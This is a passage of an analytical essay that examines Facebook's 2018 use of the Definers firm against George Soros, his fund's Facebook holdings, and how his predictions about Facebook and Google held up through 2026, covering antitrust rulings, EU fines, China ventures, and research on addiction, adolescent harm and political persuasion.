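Facebook's defence is strongest for its actions in January. Soros was a famous speculator, and he had just told an audience of investors and journalists that the company's days were numbered. A bet against its shares would have been relevant to how people judged the speech, and most companies would have wanted to know about it. BuzzFeed News noted that firms often research their opponents and that documents like the one from Definers are fairly standard in politics.

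Giving the document to reporters is harder to defend. In an old antisemitic story, rich Jews secretly direct political events, and by 2018 many people were telling it about Soros. In October, President Trump baselessly accused him of paying the protesters at a Supreme Court confirmation hearing. Others claimed he was behind a caravan of migrants heading for the United States. Whatever its employees intended, the firm was offering reporters the same kind of story when it encouraged them to see Soros as the hidden force behind Facebook's critics.

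Sandberg, who is Jewish, wrote that nobody had meant to play into an antisemitic narrative and that the interpretation was "deeply personal" to her. The published evidence does not show that anyone intended this. Carelessness is the better criticism, since political professionals in Washington almost certainly knew how people were using Soros's name.

Asked on the radio how to tell fair criticism of Soros from the antisemitic kind, Gaspard said that Soros's political activity was open to debate on the facts, but he objected to lies filtered through antisemitic tropes. The Definers document is difficult to condemn by this test, because its main claim about funding was at least partly true. Its fault was insinuation, since placing an unanswered question about who is paying next to a billionaire's name can mislead readers even when the statements are accurate.

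Facebook told the Post that the media knew about its relationship with Definers, which had invited hundreds of journalists to press calls on its behalf. BuzzFeed News wrote that such documents are usually not meant to be traced back to their sponsors. Both can be true, since a reporter may know who is behind a document while the audience may not.

### Who paid for Freedom from Facebook

Schrage wrote that Soros "was funding several of the coalition members". Gaspard said that the foundations had not been involved in any way with "funding a campaign against Facebook". These statements can both be true, because a foundation can fund a think tank's general work and the think tank can then join a campaign that someone else pays for.

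The Open Markets Institute, a member of the coalition, fits this description. Its policy director, Matt Stoller, acknowledged that it received money from Soros but said he knew of no Soros funding for the campaign. Axios identified the campaign's original funder as David Magerman, a Pennsylvania philanthropist and former hedge fund executive. So Definers correctly suspected that a wealthy backer was behind the supposedly grassroots movement, but it pointed reporters to Soros instead of Magerman.

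The coalition's spokesman, Eddie Vale, went further than Gaspard and said that no Soros money had supported its work "directly or indirectly". The absence of indirect support is difficult to prove, because a grant that covers an organisation's rent leaves it more money for its campaigns, even if it keeps separate accounts for them.

### Did Soros stand to gain?

The public evidence about Soros's investments comes mostly from 13F filings, the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list the shares they hold. The filings do not show that he had bet against Facebook, but they would not include a short position.

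In a short sale, an investor borrows a share and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less before returning it. If the share sells for $180 and later costs $150, the investor makes $30, minus fees. The 13F form covers shares that a manager owns, so it leaves out short sales. Ablan (2017), writing for Reuters, pointed out this gap and two others: the filings appear about 45 days after the quarter ends, and regulators sometimes let managers omit sensitive holdings. The form also covers holdings on only one day, so a position opened in January and closed in February would not appear.

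City A.M., a London business newspaper, overlooked the delay. In February 2018, City A.M.'s *George Soros’s fund has sold its stake in Facebook* reported that the fund had sold after Soros attacked the company in Davos. But the filing, Soros Fund Management's *Form 13F-HR* (2018), gives its holdings on 31 December 2017, 25 days before the dinner. The sale must have come before the speech. Soros Fund Management filed its next report on 15 May, and the Soros Fund Management report for the second quarter followed on 14 August. Press accounts of the four filings for the period give this sequence:

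| Date of holdings | Facebook shares | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2017 | None | City A.M. |
| 31 March 2018 | None | Washington Free Beacon |
| 30 June 2018 | 159,200, worth about $31 million | The Gazette |
| 30 September 2018 | None | The Gazette |

The figures for the summer come from a Bloomberg story that The Gazette published as *Sandberg asked staff to look into Soros holdings* (2018). Fox Business' *Soros bets on social media, BlackRock* noted that the fund bought the shares while Facebook was still dealing with the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of users. The fund sold the shares between July and September. The timing was good because Facebook's share price fell by about 20 percent in the last quarter of the year, according to Fox News.

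This does not show whether Soros had shorted the stock in January, since a fund with no Facebook shares might have had a short position or no position at all. The suspicion had some basis. Soros had become famous for betting against the pound, and Fortune had reported in January 2017 that a Dutch regulator accidentally published some of his short positions. But Facebook had good reason to announce such a bet if it found one, and neither Schrage nor Stretch mentioned any. Definers was working from public information, so it probably could not answer Sandberg's question.

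Other critics accused Soros of profiting from companies he condemned. As he spoke about addiction at the dinner, someone at the back of the room called out to ask why he was still investing in them. Soros either ignored the question or did not hear it. At the end of December, his fund had owned $4.8 million of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and smaller stakes in Twitter and Snap, but nothing in Facebook.

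In August, the Washington Free Beacon's *Soros Buys Millions in Facebook, Twitter Stocks After Bashing Tech Companies* made a similar charge. The conservative site reported that the fund had $14 million in Alphabet at the end of June, $12 million less than three months earlier, which implies about $26 million at the end of March. If the site and City A.M. counted the same classes of Alphabet shares, the fund increased its stake in Google's parent roughly fivefold in the quarter when Soros called the company a menace.

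The share purchases fit poorly with Soros's warning that the companies' days were numbered. They are consistent with his view that the companies were harmful, because a harmful company can be profitable, and he had stressed how profitable these two were. He may not have chosen the shares himself, and $31 million was less than half a percent of his fortune, which DW put at $8 billion. The purchases are weak evidence against the suspicion behind Sandberg's email, because a fund that owns Facebook shares normally loses money when the price falls.

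## What became of the predictions, 2018 to 2026

Google's parent, Alphabet, was worth roughly $800 billion on the night of the speech. On 2 September 2026 it was worth $4.11 trillion, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Anyone who shorted the stock that night and kept the position open would have lost several times the original stake.

### Growth and dominance

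Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $127.58 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), more than its revenue for all of 2017. Facebook's parent, Meta (2026), reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the same quarter, compared with about $41 billion for all of 2017.

Soros's forecast that Facebook would run out of people to sign up within three years was wrong on timing. In June 2017 Facebook announced that it had two billion monthly users, and it passed three billion in the second quarter of 2023. The third billion took about six years, whereas Soros's pattern, in which each billion took half as long as the one before, implied about two. In January 2021, when the three years ended, Facebook had about 2.8 billion users and was still growing.

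Meta no longer publishes a user figure for Facebook alone. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its family of apps, which includes Instagram and WhatsApp. That was 3 percent more than a year earlier, while revenue grew 26 percent, so most of the revenue growth came from earning more per user.

Soros's claim that the two companies controlled over half of internet advertising revenue has become less accurate, at least in the United States, where the research firm Insider Intelligence estimated their combined share at 48.4 percent in 2022. That was the first time since 2014 that it had been below half. Competitors such as Amazon and TikTok, which were growing faster, seem to have caused the decline, with little help from regulators. Facebook and Google now have a slightly smaller share of a much larger market.

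### Europe's fines, rules and taxes

Margrethe Vestager, whom Soros had described as the companies' nemesis, fined Google twice more before she left the European Commission in late 2024. Her successor, Teresa Ribera, imposed a fourth fine.

| Year | Conduct | Fine | Outcome in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Favouring its own shopping service | €2.42 billion | Court of Justice upheld it in 2024 |
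| 2018 | Tying search and the Chrome browser to Android phones | €4.34 billion | General Court cut it to about €4.13 billion in 2022; Google appealed again |
| 2019 | Restrictive contracts for search ads on other websites | €1.49 billion | General Court annulled it in 2024 |
| 2025 | Favouring its own advertising exchange | €2.95 billion | Google said it would appeal |

The fines total about €9.5 billion over eight years, excluding the one that was annulled. Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $40.58 billion, so the fines matter less than the changes Google had to make.

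The changes Google made were modest. After the shopping decision, it let rival price-comparison services bid for places in the shopping box above its search results, so rivals paid Google for the visibility they had lost. After the Android decision, it began charging European phone makers for its apps. It also showed users a screen where they could choose another search engine, but most Europeans kept using Google.

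The advertising case could go further. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission has said only the sale of part of Google's services would fix the conduct.

The Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, was partly a response to how slowly these cases moved. It sets rules in advance for the largest platforms, so the Commission doesn't have to define a market and prove an abuse each time. In March 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Google was still favouring its own services in search results, nearly eight years after fining it for favouring its own shopping service.

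The Act has come closer to regulating how Facebook makes money. In late 2023 Meta gave European users a choice between paying a monthly subscription and letting it combine their personal data for targeted ads. In April 2025 the Commission ruled that this was not a free choice and fined Meta €200 million. The fine was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but in December 2025 Meta agreed to offer a free version that uses less personal data and shows ads that are less personalised. How much this costs Meta depends on how many people choose it. Of all the European measures, this one most directly addresses Soros's complaint about data.

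Taxation has achieved much less. Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a 3 percent tax on the revenue of large digital companies across the EU, but the member states could not agree unanimously, as they needed to. France introduced its own 3 percent tax in 2019 and Britain a 2 percent tax in 2020. Google responded in Britain by adding a 2 percent fee to advertisers' bills, so its customers bore much of the cost.

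The United States has treated digital services taxes as discrimination against American companies. It threatened tariffs on French goods over France's tax, and in June 2025 Canada dropped its own tax just before the first payments were due, because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

Even without this pressure, taxes at these rates could not have been the companies' undoing. A 3 percent tax on Alphabet's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have come to about $3.8 billion, less than a tenth of its operating income.

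### The American cases

Soros thought American regulators were too weak to stand up to the companies' political influence. They have since sued both companies and won two cases against Google, although no judge has agreed to a break-up.

The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, during Trump's first term. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Although search is free to users, Mehta found that Google could raise the prices of search ads without worrying about competitors, a harm to advertisers that Soros had overlooked.

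The remedy was much milder than the ruling. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides have appealed. The government wants to overturn the decision on payments (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states that joined the case argue that without a ban on these payments, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it won by having a better product. The two sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

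The second case concerned the software that sells ads on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news page, a publisher's ad server decides what fills each space, an exchange auctions the space, and buying tools bid for advertisers. Google owned a leading product at every stage. A publisher that wanted bids from Google's many advertisers had to use Google's exchange, AdX, which Google tied to its ad server, DFP. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that this tie was illegal. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Google, through its policies, had overcharged publishers and gained control over how they priced their space. This is good support for Soros's claim that publishers had to accept whatever terms they were offered, although he was talking about social media.

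On 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order the sale of AdX and DFP. Google must instead connect both to Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and AdX must submit live bids to competing ad servers, according to the Department of Justice (2026). A publisher should then be able to leave DFP without losing access to Google's advertisers. Montoya wrote that Brinkema considered a sale too complex, objected that the government had no committed buyer, and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. The order lasts six years, rather than the fifteen the government had requested.

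The Justice Department called this substantial relief. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute disagreed, arguing in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the penalties did not match the offences. Investors seem to have agreed with him about the search case, since Alphabet's share price rose 45 percent in the year after Mehta's remedy. The advertising order is too recent to judge. Google is appealing, and publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are pressing ahead with a damages case in New York, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

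The case against Meta went worse for the government. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2020, alleging that Facebook had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. According to a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that the FTC had not proved that Meta has such a monopoly now, whether or not it had one when it bought the two companies.

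The case depended on the definition of the market, which Soros had left out of his speech. The FTC counted only apps for keeping up with friends and family. Boasberg's *Memorandum Opinion* accepted that separating these from other social media might once have made sense, but concluded that "that wall has since broken down". Users now treat TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram. TikTok could compete because it mostly shows videos by strangers, so new users don't need friends there. The network effect that had protected Facebook for a decade mattered less once people used these apps to watch videos.

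The FTC is appealing and still maintains that Meta bought its most significant competitive threats. In late August 2026, while the appeal was pending, the US Chamber of Commerce and others urged the court not to revive the case. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted three attempts to break up large technology companies, all of which failed.

The government lost the case about acquisitions and won the two about how a monopolist behaves, although Soros had said that American law dealt mainly with monopolies built through acquisitions.

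### Google, Facebook and authoritarian states

When Soros warned that American companies might compromise themselves to enter China, Google was already secretly developing a search app for the country. The Intercept revealed the project, called Dragonfly, in August 2018. Google had begun work in the spring of 2017 on the app, which would have blocked websites and searches about subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept later reported that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers, which would have made it easy for the police to identify people. About 1,400 employees signed a letter of protest, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

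Facebook had also been interested in China. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at the company, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that it had worked with the Chinese Communist Party on censorship tools and had been willing to give Beijing access to users' data. She said one tool would have flagged posts with more than 10,000 views for review by a "chief editor". Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said its interest in China had long been public and that it does not operate its services there.

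Facebook had dismissed Wynn-Williams in 2017, and she was selling a memoir, *Careless People*, but independent reporting supports part of her account. The New York Times reported in November 2016 that Facebook had built software to keep posts out of the feeds of users in particular places, as a possible means of entering the Chinese market. Her more serious claim, about data, is harder to check without the company's internal documents.

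Soros was therefore right about the temptation, and probably more right than he knew, but the alliance did not happen. Dragonfly never launched, and Facebook remains blocked in China. Russia, the other country he named, blocked Facebook in March 2022 after invading Ukraine, and a Moscow court then labelled Meta's activities extremist. Google removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in September 2021, but only after the Russian authorities threatened to prosecute its local staff, a form of coercion that Soros's warning about willing partners did not cover.

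At Davos in January 2019, Soros warned about AI and shifted his focus from the American companies to the Chinese state, using China's planned social credit system as his main example. A year later he returned to Facebook, accusing it of having an informal arrangement with Trump to help each other. Facebook denied this.

### Compulsive use

The best test of Soros's claim about addiction is an experiment that the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published in 2022 as *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that tracked their phone use. The researchers offered some of them $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. Others could set daily time limits that were hard to override.

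The payments cut use by about 56 minutes a day, and people kept using the apps less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The time limits cut use by about 22 minutes a day without any payment. People who were already using their phones as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set limits. The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use, which would be about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps.

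This is evidence that many people act against goals they still hold. Soros needed such evidence for his argument but gave none in his speech. It does not support his stronger claim about lost autonomy, because the participants knew what they wanted and used the tool once they had it. The 31 percent figure also depends on the model, and it is a share of time, so it does not mean that 31 percent of users are addicts.

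More recent work suggests that clinical addiction is much rarer than the word's popularity implies. In a 2025 study of American Instagram users, the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18 percent felt at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction.

### Harm to adolescents

In March 2026 two juries ruled against Meta within two days. Jurors in New Mexico ordered it to pay the state $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its apps. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman had sued Meta and Google, saying that Instagram and YouTube had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal the first verdict, and Google said it would appeal the second.

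The larger blow came in August, when Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health. It agreed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook and to put teenagers in accounts suited to their age, as Veiga reported. The sum exceeds all the Commission's fines on Google combined, and American authorities obtained it using laws other than antitrust. Meta could still afford it. The settlement added $9.89 billion to its third-quarter costs, but without that charge its operating income would have been about $22.9 billion, up from $20.5 billion a year earlier.

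A jury decides whether a company harmed one person, and a settlement leaves that question undecided. Research on whether social media harms adolescents in general remains divided. In a study published in 2025, Jason Nagata and colleagues followed almost 12,000 American children for three years. When a child's social media use rose above his or her own average, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester, who followed some 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14, found no sign that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

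Both studies are observational, so something else in a child's life could explain a link or hide one. Average effects are also a poor guide to the effects on the most vulnerable children, who are the most likely to end up in court. Soros said only that engineered addiction "can be very harmful, particularly for adolescents", and this cautious claim holds up reasonably well.

### Political persuasion

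Soros's claim that manipulation had "already played an important role" in the 2016 election still has little evidence behind it. In the nearest large test, Allcott, Gentzkow and many colleagues, working with Meta, paid about 20,000 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts before the 2020 election, one group for six weeks and a comparison group for one week. In results published in 2024, the researchers found no significant effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. Staying off Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but that result did not meet the threshold they had set in advance.

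This counts against the idea that a few weeks of using Facebook can put voters under someone else's control. The study could not detect the effects of using the site for ten years, or effects on people who never use it but whose politicians and newspapers respond to what spreads there.

Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found that the posts people see can affect their political attitudes. In late 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported that showing people fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days warmed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Moving to the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions to the right, and moving back to the chronological feed did not reverse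 this, apparently because users kept following the conservative accounts that the algorithm had led them to.
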